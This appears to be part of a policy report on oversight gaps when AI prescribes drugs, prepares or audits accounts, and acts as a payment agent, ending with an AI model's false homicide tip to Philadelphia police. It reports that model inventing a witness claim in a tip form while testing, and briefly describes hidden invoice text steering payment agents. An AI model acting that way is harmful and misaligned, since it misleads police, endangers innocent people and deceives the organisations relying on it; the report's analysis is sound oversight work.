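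Utah's telehealth law expects a provider to take a relevant history before prescribing. Under the agreement, Doctronic's system is "considered in compliance" with that duty if it follows the workflow. Checking whether someone followed the steps is reasonable for a clinician, who may skip a question when tired. A program will rarely skip a question and is more likely to accept a wrong answer, which that check will not reveal, although the physicians who review renewals may catch some of these errors.

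The system also works with less information than a patient's own physician would have. Surescripts shows which prescriptions a patient has filled, but it does not reliably reveal failing kidneys or a recent hospital stay. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's electronic health record, but recommended only that the company encourage patients to provide it. Patients could choose a free telehealth visit instead, and Doctronic would record why anyone declined both. The office's best argument is that physicians and pharmacists also renew prescriptions with limited information. A physician covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests without looking at recent tests, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah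 have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude many of the patients who would benefit most. But the office concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illness, the area in which Doctronic works.

The office also relies on the drug list, which it says leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to accept, because the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, several statins and the thyroid hormone levothyroxine, and the office's own memo names kidney, liver and thyroid tests among the results that could inform a renewal. The memo also proposes requiring current laboratory values before Doctronic renews the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, and a blood test for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone.

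A physician's name on a prescription normally matters because the physician answers to the licensing authorities and so has a reason to review the prescription before signing. But Utah agreed not to enforce its conduct rules against a Doctronic physician who relies on the system "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The state therefore allows review in name only, and a physician who worries about a renewal and calls the patient arguably loses this protection. The drafters probably wanted ordinary standards to apply to anyone who treats a patient, which is sensible, but the named prescriber then takes the least legal risk by doing nothing.

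Members of the public could easily get a different impression from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office assures them of "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and describes the licensing standards for these professionals as "untouched". That assurance may hold while physicians still review every renewal before it goes out, because their role is then more than nominal. It is much harder to defend once the system sends renewals by itself.

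Patients can still sue, but Doctronic's terms of service claimed that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its May memo, the office asked Doctronic to remove the malpractice waiver and exempt renewals from the cap. It now bars companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to self-insure or buy cover for AI errors. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI bears the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor.

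### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing physicians, learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. On 20 April 2026 the board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because someone has to consider side effects, new drug interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, a family physician, later gave The Philadelphia Inquirer the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

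The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the directors of the licensing division and the AI office replied that a physician still approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They saw no reason to suspend the pilot, which in their view already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. In a footnote, they complained that the members had acted outside a public meeting. They also invited the board to look at the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

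The state and the board were partly arguing about different things. The state's answer is a good one for April, when a physician approved every renewal before it went out. The board was worried about renewals without a clinician's assessment, which the later phases of the pilot would allow. The state reported no serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months, but that is little evidence of how the system would perform alone, because physicians were checking everything.

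The board's criticism also seems to have improved the pilot. About two weeks after the letter, the office proposed dropping flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding questions about bleeding before any renewal of a blood thinner. It cited concerns from members of the medical and pharmacy boards. The list no longer includes flecainide or butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office.

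In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) also urged the board to press for strong safeguards. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI in medicine, attributes most of the resistance to doctors' fears about their income. Those fears may well explain some of it, but a financial motive would not make the point about ulcers wrong.

The FDA could settle the federal question but has chosen not to press it. Its spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the agency wants to encourage innovation while keeping safety central. Marty Makary, as FDA commissioner, spoke of wanting to "get out of the way", according to STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*. Utah's agreement with Doctronic waives no federal law, and the company must obtain any federal permits it needs. Its executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Public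 Citizen (2026), a consumer group that wants the pilot suspended, quotes a warning that "nothing will happen" if the FDA takes no action against the company.

A bill in Congress would let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval. Bressman takes the bill as a sign that the present law is at best unsettled. In *The First AI Drug Prescriber*, Aaron and Robertson (2026) point to Doctronic's description of an assessment that "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow". That description supports the company's claim to be practising medicine, but it also makes the lack of a licence harder to ignore.

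Doctronic's original term ended in October 2026. The office can extend it, but said it still had to decide whether to do so, and does not appear to have announced a decision. The programme has meanwhile grown. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. Nolla's system goes further than renewing prescriptions, because it is allowed to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams and gels for it. Its agreement excludes children and pregnant patients, among others, and forbids stronger drugs such as isotretinoin.

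### Proposals to license the software

Software cannot hold a medical licence, so one remedy is to create a licence for software. Bressman and three colleagues proposed this in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), following the stages of a physician's career. As Penn LDI describes the plan, a model would first have to pass technical tests of defined skills, similar to national board examinations. It would then work under supervision in an accredited centre, much like a medical resident. The licence would specify which tasks the model may do, for which patients, and how independently.

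Each hospital would decide which of those tasks to allow, and could switch the model off if its results fell below the hospital's standards. The model would undergo updated tests every year, and a board would review its clinical performance. A digital licensing board would hear complaints, and could put a system on probation, order changes or revoke its licence. It would also keep a public database of disciplined models. For high-risk tasks or a restricted licence, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for harm, but liability would shift to the developer as the system gained independence.

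Much of this would restore what the Utah agreement left out, especially a standard test before the start. The liability rule is also an improvement, because a developer that has to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it.

*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, proposes a similar scheme with a more exact entry requirement. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman imagined a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. To work there, a model would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialty examination. It would then treat a set number of patients in the clinic while clinicians reviewed the cases. After that, it would receive a licence limited to defined tasks in that setting. The licence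 might allow it to take histories and recommend next steps but not to prescribe without a clinician. The model would be monitored throughout and would have to renew its licence every year or two.

Both teams want national standards. Bressman and colleagues would ideally create a federal board, while the FDA would assess models before they reach the market and state medical boards would handle discipline. Bergman's team wants Congress to set up an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by fees from developers. The office's certificates would bind the states. States would still control matters such as supervision and scope of practice, but Bergman's team would steer them away from judging clinical competence.

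The Cicero Institute wants states to act now. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many of them following the institute's model. These bills would change the law more deeply than Utah's sandbox, which only suspends enforcement for named companies for a limited time. A licence for software would close the coverage gap, but its effect on patient safety would depend on what the system must do to qualify. If each state sets its own standard, the result could resemble American medical training before the Flexner Report. But Congress may take years to act, and patients in counties without enough doctors are already going without care.

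### Does passing a human examination predict safe practice?

The two licensing teams differ on how much an examination is worth. Bergman's team makes the physicians' own examination the entry requirement. Bressman, writing less than two weeks before their article appeared, thought that passing a board-style examination was "no longer a meaningful benchmark" for AI. Neither team would license a model on its marks alone, so they disagree mainly about how much supervised work should follow a pass.

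An examination is informative about a physician partly because people who have one clinical ability usually have others. Someone who can choose the right drug in a written case can usually also tell that a patient is confused or has just contradicted themselves, and examiners can leave much of that to supervised training. They cannot assume that a model's abilities occur together in the same way. Bressman argues that a high score can hide several faults: inventing facts, agreeing too readily with the user, failing when a case looks slightly unfamiliar, and answering the same question differently on different days. The argument does not rest on measurements, but the inconsistent doses for kidney patients described earlier are an example of the last fault.

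Written questions also tend to supply the facts that a candidate needs. A question might describe a 70-year-old on apixaban who has black stools and a falling blood count, and a model that has learned from medical textbooks should recognise internal bleeding at once. But a patient who wants a renewal may not have noticed the black stools, or may say everything is fine to get the renewal before the pills run out tomorrow. Perhaps nobody has measured the blood count. The examination score is very little evidence of what the system will do when these facts are missing.

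As evidence, Doctronic offered a study in which its own scientists compared the system with physicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. They reported that the leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. Treatments matched more often than diagnoses, so either many of these conditions call for the same treatment or the comparison was loose. Agreement with a physician also doesn't guarantee a good result for the patient. Most importantly, urgent care differs from renewing a drug that someone has taken for years. Bressman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have asked for data on refills before the pilot began, and that seems right.

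Even when a test covers the right task, its results may not hold in a new place. Bergman uses the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns hospitals of a life-threatening reaction to infection, to show that good results reported by a vendor do not guarantee good results among a hospital's own patients. Test results can also go out of date, because a developer can replace a model overnight, whereas a physician who passes an examination is the same person the following month. The yearly retest that Bressman and colleagues suggest may be too infrequent for software that changes several times a year.

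A failing mark is still a good reason to keep a model away from patients, and a pass could reasonably justify a supervised trial. For prescription renewals, a more useful entry test would try the system on simulated patients who leave out or misstate one important fact, and count how often it renews the drug anyway. Physicians could take the same test, which would also show how much a hurried human review of the refill queue catches.

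## Finding the gap in financial audit: checks that look for human motives and human slips

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and the investors and lenders who rely on them usually cannot check them. An outside auditor therefore examines the accounts and gives an opinion on them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing public companies. Its fraud standard, *AS 2401*, requires the auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, "whether due to error or fraud". Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not certainty, and a misstatement is material if it could affect the decisions of people who use the accounts.

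A company may use AI to prepare its accounts, and an auditor may use it to check them. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the auditing standards that most other countries use or adapt. Its *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) cites a survey, described in an April 2024 publication, in which one in three audit partners saw companies in their main industry using AI in financial reporting or planning to.

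### When AI prepares the accounts

A manufacturer might use an AI system to read suppliers' invoices and record them in the ledger. The cost of repairing a machine is an expense and reduces this year's profit. The cost of improving a machine is recorded as an asset, and the company spreads that cost over several years. Suppose the system records a repair as an improvement whenever the invoice mentions a new part. If it does this 4,000 times in a year, at an average of $1,500, the company has wrongly treated $6 million of expenses as assets. That total could well be material, even though each entry is trivial.

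In 2001 and early 2002, executives at the telecoms company WorldCom deliberately moved about $3.8 billion of network costs from expenses to assets to inflate reported profits. They used a small number of very large entries, a pattern that standard fraud tests are suited to detect.

Auditors organise their search for fraud around the "fraud triangle" of incentive, opportunity and rationalisation. A finance director might have a bonus that depends on profit, the power to change the ledger, and a belief that next quarter's results will make up the difference. An AI system has no bonus and doesn't need to justify its entries to itself. It has the opportunity to misstate the accounts, but so does any program that posts entries, so looking for opportunity is little help to the auditor. The triangle is still useful for the people around the system. A manager who notices that the system's error overstates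 profit has a reason to leave it uncorrected, and if they do, the misstatement becomes deliberate.

Auditors must also ask managers whether they know of or suspect any fraud. In this case the managers will truthfully say no, because nobody has noticed anything. The auditor would learn more by asking who last compared a batch of the system's entries with the invoices, and what that person found.

Managers can override a company's controls, so auditors have to carry out three further procedures, which PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* sets out. They examine journal entries (the individual records that make up the ledger), review accounting estimates for bias, and consider whether significant unusual transactions have a genuine business purpose. PCAOB's *Audit Focus*, a staff publication, repeats the characteristics of fraudulent entries from AS 2401. None of them fits the repair invoices:

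| Characteristic of the entry | What it may reveal about a person | Would it flag the AI system's entries? |
|---|---|---|
| It goes to an unrelated, unusual or seldom-used account | Someone is hiding a cost where few people look | No, because staff use the machinery account all the time |
| The person who made it does not usually make entries | A senior manager is bypassing the accounts staff | No, because the system posts every day, though it might stand out in its first month |
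| It comes at the end of the period or after closing, with little or no explanation | Someone is closing the gap to a profit target | No, because the entries run through the whole year and each has a plausible explanation |
| It has no account number and dates from before or during the preparation of the accounts | Someone is adjusting figures outside the ledger | No, because the system fills in every field |
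| It contains round numbers or a consistent ending number | Someone made up the amount | No, because the amounts come from real invoices |

AS 2401 also points auditors towards accounts that "have been prone to errors in the past", but that helps only after someone has found the errors. The review of estimates is more promising because auditors compare the previous year's significant estimates with what happened. If a model always underestimates how many customers will fail to pay, this comparison will show it, whether or not anyone had a motive.

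Auditors also test for honest mistakes, and those tests are more likely to catch the repairs. An auditor who picked 40 additions to the machinery account and read the invoices would probably find repairs among them. Comparing repair costs with last year's would show a sudden fall, unless the system was already making the same mistake then. Much then depends on how the auditor responds to the first wrong entry. A clerk's error may be a slip that affects nothing else, but if the AI system made the error, the auditor should expect it to have treated every similar invoice the same way and check them all. International standards already require auditors to investigate the cause of errors they find in a sample, so auditors need to change their habits more than they need a new rule.

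### Auditors have tested software for decades

Many auditors would point out that companies have long kept their books on computers. Auditors test a control to see that it works, rather than recheck every calculation a program makes. They then test the company's change management (whether anyone can alter the program without approval) and its access controls (who can log in and what they can do there). The current international standard on responding to risks, ISA 330, treats an automated control as likely to work consistently unless somebody changes the program. This approach suits the repair invoices in one respect, because the error is so regular that putting a single repair invoice with a new part through the system would reveal it.

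But change and access tests show only that the company is running the version it approved, and that version may have been wrong from the start. With ordinary software, an auditor can read the rule, such as one that sends every invoice over $5,000 to a manager. A language model has no such rule for telling repairs from improvements, so the auditor has to test it on many kinds of invoices. The model may also classify the same invoice differently on different days, or its supplier may update it when the company has changed nothing.

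In August, IAASB (2026) released drafts of three revised standards, including ISA 330. *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by the Australian standard-setter AUASB, mentions new guidance on how emerging technologies may affect the consistency of automated controls. That guidance is sensible, but another change in the same draft could make the repair problem harder to find. At present, auditors must do some direct testing of every material class of transactions, however low they think the risk is. The draft would drop that requirement and let auditors rely on tests of controls alone, but only when the risk is neither significant nor towards the higher end of the range and the controls make it acceptably low. They would then have to evaluate whether their evidence was good enough.

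For a simple and stable control, this would save unnecessary work. But recording routine purchases has traditionally looked low-risk, so an auditor might test the controls around the AI system and never examine the 40 invoices. A careful auditor would treat the AI system itself as a reason to rate the risk higher, and the final standard could usefully make that explicit. The IAASB is taking comments until 15 December 2026.

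### When AI does the auditor's work

In 2024, large American firms told the PCAOB that staff could use generative AI for administrative documents and first drafts of memos, according to the trade site Going Concern. Less than two years later, the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), said firms were adopting generative and agentic AI "at pace" (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). A model may now read a company's contracts or draft the auditor's conclusion about them, so four safeguards on the auditor's work need to be re-examined: independence, professional scepticism, documentation and review by a partner.

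Independence rules restrict auditors' shareholdings, family ties and business relationships with the companies they audit. A model has no shares or relatives for these rules to restrict. The rules also limit what other services a firm may sell to a company it audits, partly to keep the firm from auditing its own work. AI can undermine that protection without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose a company uses a language model to decide which of its contracts contain leases, and its auditor checks the answer with the same model. The auditor is independent of the company, but if the model overlooked a clause the first time, it may overlook it again during the audit.

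FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) suggests having one model review another's work, since different models have different capabilities and biases. The FRC thinks even the same model can provide a meaningful review if given different instructions. That is plausible for mistakes that vary between runs, but less so for a misunderstanding the model acquired in training. The PCAOB plans to propose changes to its independence rules in early 2027. PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* gives changes in the audit environment as one reason. The project description does not mention shared models, but they could be among those changes.

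Professional scepticism means keeping a questioning mind and assessing evidence critically. Auditors need it above all with managers who want a particular answer. A model has no interest in the company's profit, so an auditor may relax, but the FRC lists five ways in which its output can still be deficient:

- hallucinations, or invented information;
- omissions;
- distortions of meaning or emphasis;
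- faulty reasoning;
- inconsistencies, either within an output or with earlier ones.

Omissions are particularly hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. An auditor can also be misled by a tool that works correctly. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool checks contracts for leases and summarises any it finds. The auditor mistakes the result for a summary of the whole contracts and misses obligations that the company should have recorded as liabilities. A sceptical auditor would work out what the tool was not looking for and read a few of the contracts in which it found nothing.

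The FRC also describes a hypothetical tool that summarises the minutes of board meetings. The tool divides the minutes into numbered passages, summarises each meeting, looks for themes across all of them, and then combines the results, citing a passage for every point. It is instructed to include anything that might be relevant. The auditor must still read the minutes. The hypothetical firm considered a more elaborate tool that might have made this unnecessary, but doubted that current models could produce good enough summaries consistently. The tool therefore saves less time than one might expect, and it mainly helps by directing the auditor's attention to passages that matter. Reading the minutes keeps the review from being nominal, but a tired auditor could skip this step without the audit file showing it.

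Under the international standard on audit documentation, an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit should be able to understand from the file what the team did and why it reached its conclusions. If a model drafts the conclusion, the file may contain a well-argued case that no member of the team thought through. The IAASB's catalog lists several questions that auditors still want answered, including whether to keep the data that went into a tool and whether to record every change to its settings or only the final ones.

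The question about settings matters most with a language model. An auditor might reword a question five times until the model agrees with the company's managers, then file only the fifth version. Anyone reading the file would think the model had agreed at once. The IAASB chose not to put specific documentation requirements in its draft standard on audit evidence. Kingsley Napley's *Navigating Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the FRC's 2025 guidance, which covers documentation for AI tools, a landmark. In the board-minutes example, the auditor records the use of the tool and how its output affected the work, while the firm keeps the remaining documentation centrally. For a drafted conclusion, the file should also include the model version and every prompt, including those whose answers the auditor rejected.

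The last safeguard is the engagement partner, who directs the team, reviews its work and takes responsibility for the opinion. International standards define the team as the individuals who perform the audit, so a model is not a member. They treat it as a technological resource, which the firm must approve and the partner must use appropriately. The standards therefore cover the model to some extent, but approving a tool is different from supervising a colleague. A partner reading a junior's memo often knows where that junior struggles, and clumsy passages suggest where to look. A model's draft can read just as well when the model has made up a clause as when the clause exists.

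### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published Deloitte's review of the system the government uses to penalise jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the review, which was consulting work, not a financial audit. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist, including a book attributed to a law professor. It also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

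Deloitte acknowledged that some footnotes and references were incorrect and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. In the corrected version, published that October, Deloitte disclosed that the team had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

Auditing standards did not apply to the report, so it is not evidence of how often audits go wrong. But large firms like Deloitte also have senior staff review consulting work before it goes out, and that review missed errors that a search for each title could have exposed. Reviewers have usually been able to assume that a colleague who cites a book has at least seen it, and to spend their time on the argument. That assumption fails with a language model, which can produce a convincing reference to a book that doesn't exist. The equivalent in an audit would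 be a memo that relies on a nonexistent contract clause. Numbered passages like those in the FRC's example would help if the reviewer opens them.

### What regulators expect and what inspectors find

According to the FRC, its 2026 guidance was the first from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI. It recommends that firms test a tool for each intended use, including unusual cases and known weaknesses, and consider retesting it if an update materially changes its performance. It leaves the amount of testing and human review to professional judgement. If a tool does consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, the FRC accepts that less review may be appropriate. Reducing review is reasonable as long as the test cases resemble the firm's real audits.

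The IAASB has also preferred guidance to new rules for AI tools. It held roundtables with 243 participants and reported that its quality management standards remain a strong foundation but need greater practical clarity (IAASB, 2026). The IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* describes a series of four guides that will add no requirements. The first is available, and the others should follow by August 2027. Smaller firms may need the guides most, because they tend to buy their tools and suppliers often withhold the details needed to check whether a tool works as intended.

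The PCAOB has moved more slowly. It amended its standards in 2024 to cover technology-assisted analysis, but the professional body CalCPA points out that the amendments do not address AI specifically. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that PCAOB member Christina Ho said in November 2025 that the regulator had fallen behind. PCAOB staff now plan guidance on the use of what the agenda calls "super intelligence" by auditors and by companies in their financial reporting.

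The PCAOB is also considering changes to AS 2401, partly because of developments in technology. But the project concerns "intentional acts that result in material misstatements", so it probably wouldn't cover the 4,000 repair invoices. There is a good case for keeping the standard limited to fraud. The staff guidance would then be the natural place to tell auditors that a clean result from the journal-entry screens is no evidence that an AI system has classified entries correctly.

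Inspectors have found problems with auditors' use of much simpler technology than AI. The IAASB's catalog reports three recurring deficiencies in how auditors use automated tools: they do not consistently consider whether the input data are relevant and reliable, whether the tool works as designed, or whether its output serves the purpose of the test. Journal-entry testing, which screens for fraud, also often goes wrong even when only people could be responsible. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus Points a Lens on Journal Entries* (2025) reports that staff were still finding "a large number of deficiencies" in this work. AI therefore has to be compared with the often poor journal-entry testing that auditors actually do.

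More recent inspection results for the largest firms look better. EY attributes its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and people, including wider use of AI. It is hard to know how much weight to give these results. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) argues that there is reason to suspect the PCAOB's inspectors are under pressure to overlook problems at the biggest firms. Even if the results are sound, they do not reflect EY's newer investments in generative and agentic tools.

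### Testing every transaction

Auditors usually examine a sample because nobody has time to read 50,000 invoices, but software can read them all. A tool that compared each invoice with its ledger entry could list all 4,000 misclassified repairs, so the auditor would not have to estimate the total. It could also find ten large errors that a sample would probably miss. The FRC accepts that a firm may reasonably tolerate more mistakes from an AI tool if the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion is still lower than with the alternatives. These benefits are a strong argument for using AI, and a rule that demanded perfect output would lose them.

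The FRC warns that results covering a whole population may be less conclusive about any one transaction than traditional testing. An auditor can read an invoice and phone the factory to find out whether the work improved the machine, but the tool has only the words on the invoice. The tool may also flag thousands of harmless entries. Some regulators objected when earlier IAASB guidance seemed to let auditors set aside such results and go back to a sample, arguing that auditors cannot "unsee" what a tool has shown them. The regulators are right, but their position gives firms a reason to avoid tools that flag too much.

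The comparison with traditional testing is also difficult because, as the FRC concedes, it may be impossible to quantify how persuasive each kind of evidence is. A firm can still measure how often a tool is wrong before relying on it, by running it on invoices that experienced accountants have already classified, including plenty of repairs that mention new parts. Without this test, the firm might rely on a tool that shares a model with the company's own system and misses every mistake in the 50,000 invoices.

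## Finding the gap at work: supervision, discipline and intent when an AI agent acts for an organisation

Auditors rely heavily on a company's own controls, and many of those controls work by influencing employees. A payments clerk who steals can lose their job and go to prison, and one who makes a careless mistake will probably remember being reprimanded for it. If the company gives the clerk's work to an AI agent, the agent has no job to lose, and a reprimand may have no effect on it.

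### What each control relies on

| Control | Why it works on an employee | What changes with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Past conduct is a guide to future conduct, and a bad reference follows a person to the next job | Test results can replace references, but an update to the model can make them out of date |
| Training | The employee remembers the lesson and can't later plead ignorance | Written instructions reach every copy at once, but cover only what their author thought of |
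| Limited authority | The payment system refuses anything above the employee's limit | Little, if the agent has its own account and its own limit |
| Separation of duties | Two people have separate interests and rarely make the same slip | Two copies of one model may make the same mistake for the same reason |
| Supervision | A manager notices odd behaviour, and a warned employee takes more care | The agent may finish thousands of tasks before anyone looks |
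| Discipline | People fear losing pay or their job, and colleagues take note | The company can switch the agent off, but cannot count on that prospect to deter it |
| Personal liability | People fear lawsuits and prosecution | The agent has no money or liberty to lose, so any penalty falls on people and firms |

Discipline and personal liability work because people fear sanctions. Vetting works partly for the same reason, since people protect a reputation they will need later. Training and supervision rely on people remembering warnings, and separation of duties relies on the people involved having separate interests. Limited authority depends on none of these, so it transfers best to an AI agent.

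A company should not simply give an AI agent the same payment limit as a clerk. A clerk who may approve up to $5,000 at a time and handles 30 invoices a day can misdirect at most $150,000 a day. An agent with the same limit that handles 3,000 invoices a day could misdirect $15 million. The limit on each payment also kept the clerk's daily total low, because a clerk can process only a few invoices a day. With an agent, the company has to set a daily limit explicitly.

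An agent that starts each task afresh also doesn't remember being corrected. A clerk who is told off for paying an invoice twice will probably be careful next time, but the agent will repeat the mistake unless someone adds a warning to its instructions or stored notes. The warning then reaches every copy of the agent the same day, faster than any manager could get it to 200 clerks.

### One model as requester and approver

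Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one can complete it alone. For payments, one employee requests the money and another approves it. The second employee can catch a mistyped amount, and a requester who wants to steal needs an accomplice who could also lose their job. Two employees can still agree to steal together, but few people will risk asking a colleague.

Suppose a company uses one language model both to request and to approve payments, with a separate login for each step. A fraudster posing as a regular supplier emails an invoice for $48,000 and says the supplier's bank details have changed. The requesting agent reads the email, updates the account number and requests the payment. The approving agent reads the same email, finds that the account number matches, and releases the money.

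Whether this breaks the company's policy depends on the wording. If the policy forbids *employees* to approve their own payment requests, it doesn't apply to either agent, and there is a coverage gap. If the policy requires two different *users*, the two logins satisfy it. An auditor looking for signs of collusion would find none, because the agents had no dishonest plan.

How much the second step helps depends on how often both agents miss the same fraud:

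chance that both miss it = chance that the requester misses it × chance that the approver misses it when the requester has

Suppose the requesting agent and the approving agent each miss one in ten fraudulent changes of bank details. If their errors are unrelated, both miss 1% of the frauds (0.1 × 0.1). If the approver instead misses nine in ten of the frauds that got past the requester, both miss 9% (0.1 × 0.9), barely better than the 10% that one agent would miss alone. The 9% is illustrative, but the measurements in the next section show that models' errors do overlap.

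Attackers can also exploit the overlap. A language model may follow an instruction hidden in a document it reads, such as white text on an invoice telling it to treat the new account as verified. Both agents read the invoice, so the same text could mislead both.

Human requesters and approvers also fall for fake suppliers, often because the approver sees only the email that fooled the requester. The standard remedy, phoning the supplier on a number already in the company's records, works equally well for agents. The payment software can hold any payment to a changed account until someone has made the call. The approver then has evidence that did not come from the fraudster, which matters more than whether a second person or a second model looks at the email.

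### Who answers for the agent's mistakes

If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist during a shift, the cyclist can sue the driver's employer, even if the employer trained and supervised the driver well, because the law makes employers answer for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, described computer programs in 2006 as instrumentalities of the people who use them, which puts an AI agent in the same category as the driver's van rather than the driver. Someone harmed by an agent may therefore have to prove that the company using it was itself careless. That takes evidence about how the company chose, tested and monitored the software, and the company holds most of that evidence.

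Contract law closed its part of the gap early. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. If an AI purchasing agent orders 10,000 chairs instead of 1,000, the company probably can't get out of the order just because no employee placed it.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, was an early ruling on false statements by a chatbot. Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot suggested that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's staff later refused the reduced fare because the airline did not allow retroactive applications. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal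 took this to mean that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", and rejected the idea. It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure it was accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

Hedley (2024), writing to a mailing list of private-law scholars, called the ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. The criticism is fair, since the ruling binds no other court and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. But the tribunal hardly needed that information, because it was judging the airline's care rather than the chatbot's.

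Later American rulings have gone both ways. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a job applicant alleged that Workday's screening software had rejected applications because of race, age and disability. Anti-discrimination law covers employers and their agents. Workday was not the employer, but the federal judge let the case go ahead on the theory that it was the employers' agent, because they had given it the job of rejecting candidates. It made no difference that software did the rejecting. The judge applied an old statute according to the function Workday performed, but did not decide whether anyone had suffered discrimination.

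ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and a Georgia court rejected his claim in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). One reason was that nobody at OpenAI had known of the statement, so the company could not have published it knowing it was false. The judge also found no negligence, citing the company's efforts to reduce errors and its warnings to users, and noted that the journalist had not believed the statement.

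California later put the main point of *Moffatt* into a statute. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they took proper care or that the harm was unforeseeable, so the statute does not make companies liable for harm caused by an agent in the way they would be for harm caused by a driver they employ.

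### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then perform them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the model from buying anything, opening or logging in to accounts, giving personal data or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. On a page with a police tip form, the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

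Few employers would think to tell a new employee not to pose as a murder witness. People arrive at work knowing they shouldn't, so their instructions can be short. Anthropic's list of prohibitions would probably have been enough for a human tester.

The company found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the company alerted the police on 7 October and met them the next day, while a note on Anthropic's own report says it shared the finding on 8 October. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about the tip until the company contacted them. They searched their records and found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. They saw no sign of a breach of their systems, but called the two-month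 delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police agreed that the impact was limited, but credited their own safeguards. They still took seriously that an AI system had presented invented information as though it came from someone with knowledge of a killing. A spam filter was a useful safeguard here because it can stop a tip without anyone working out who sent it or why. A more convincing tip might have got through and taken up days of detectives' time, or put an innocent person under suspicion.

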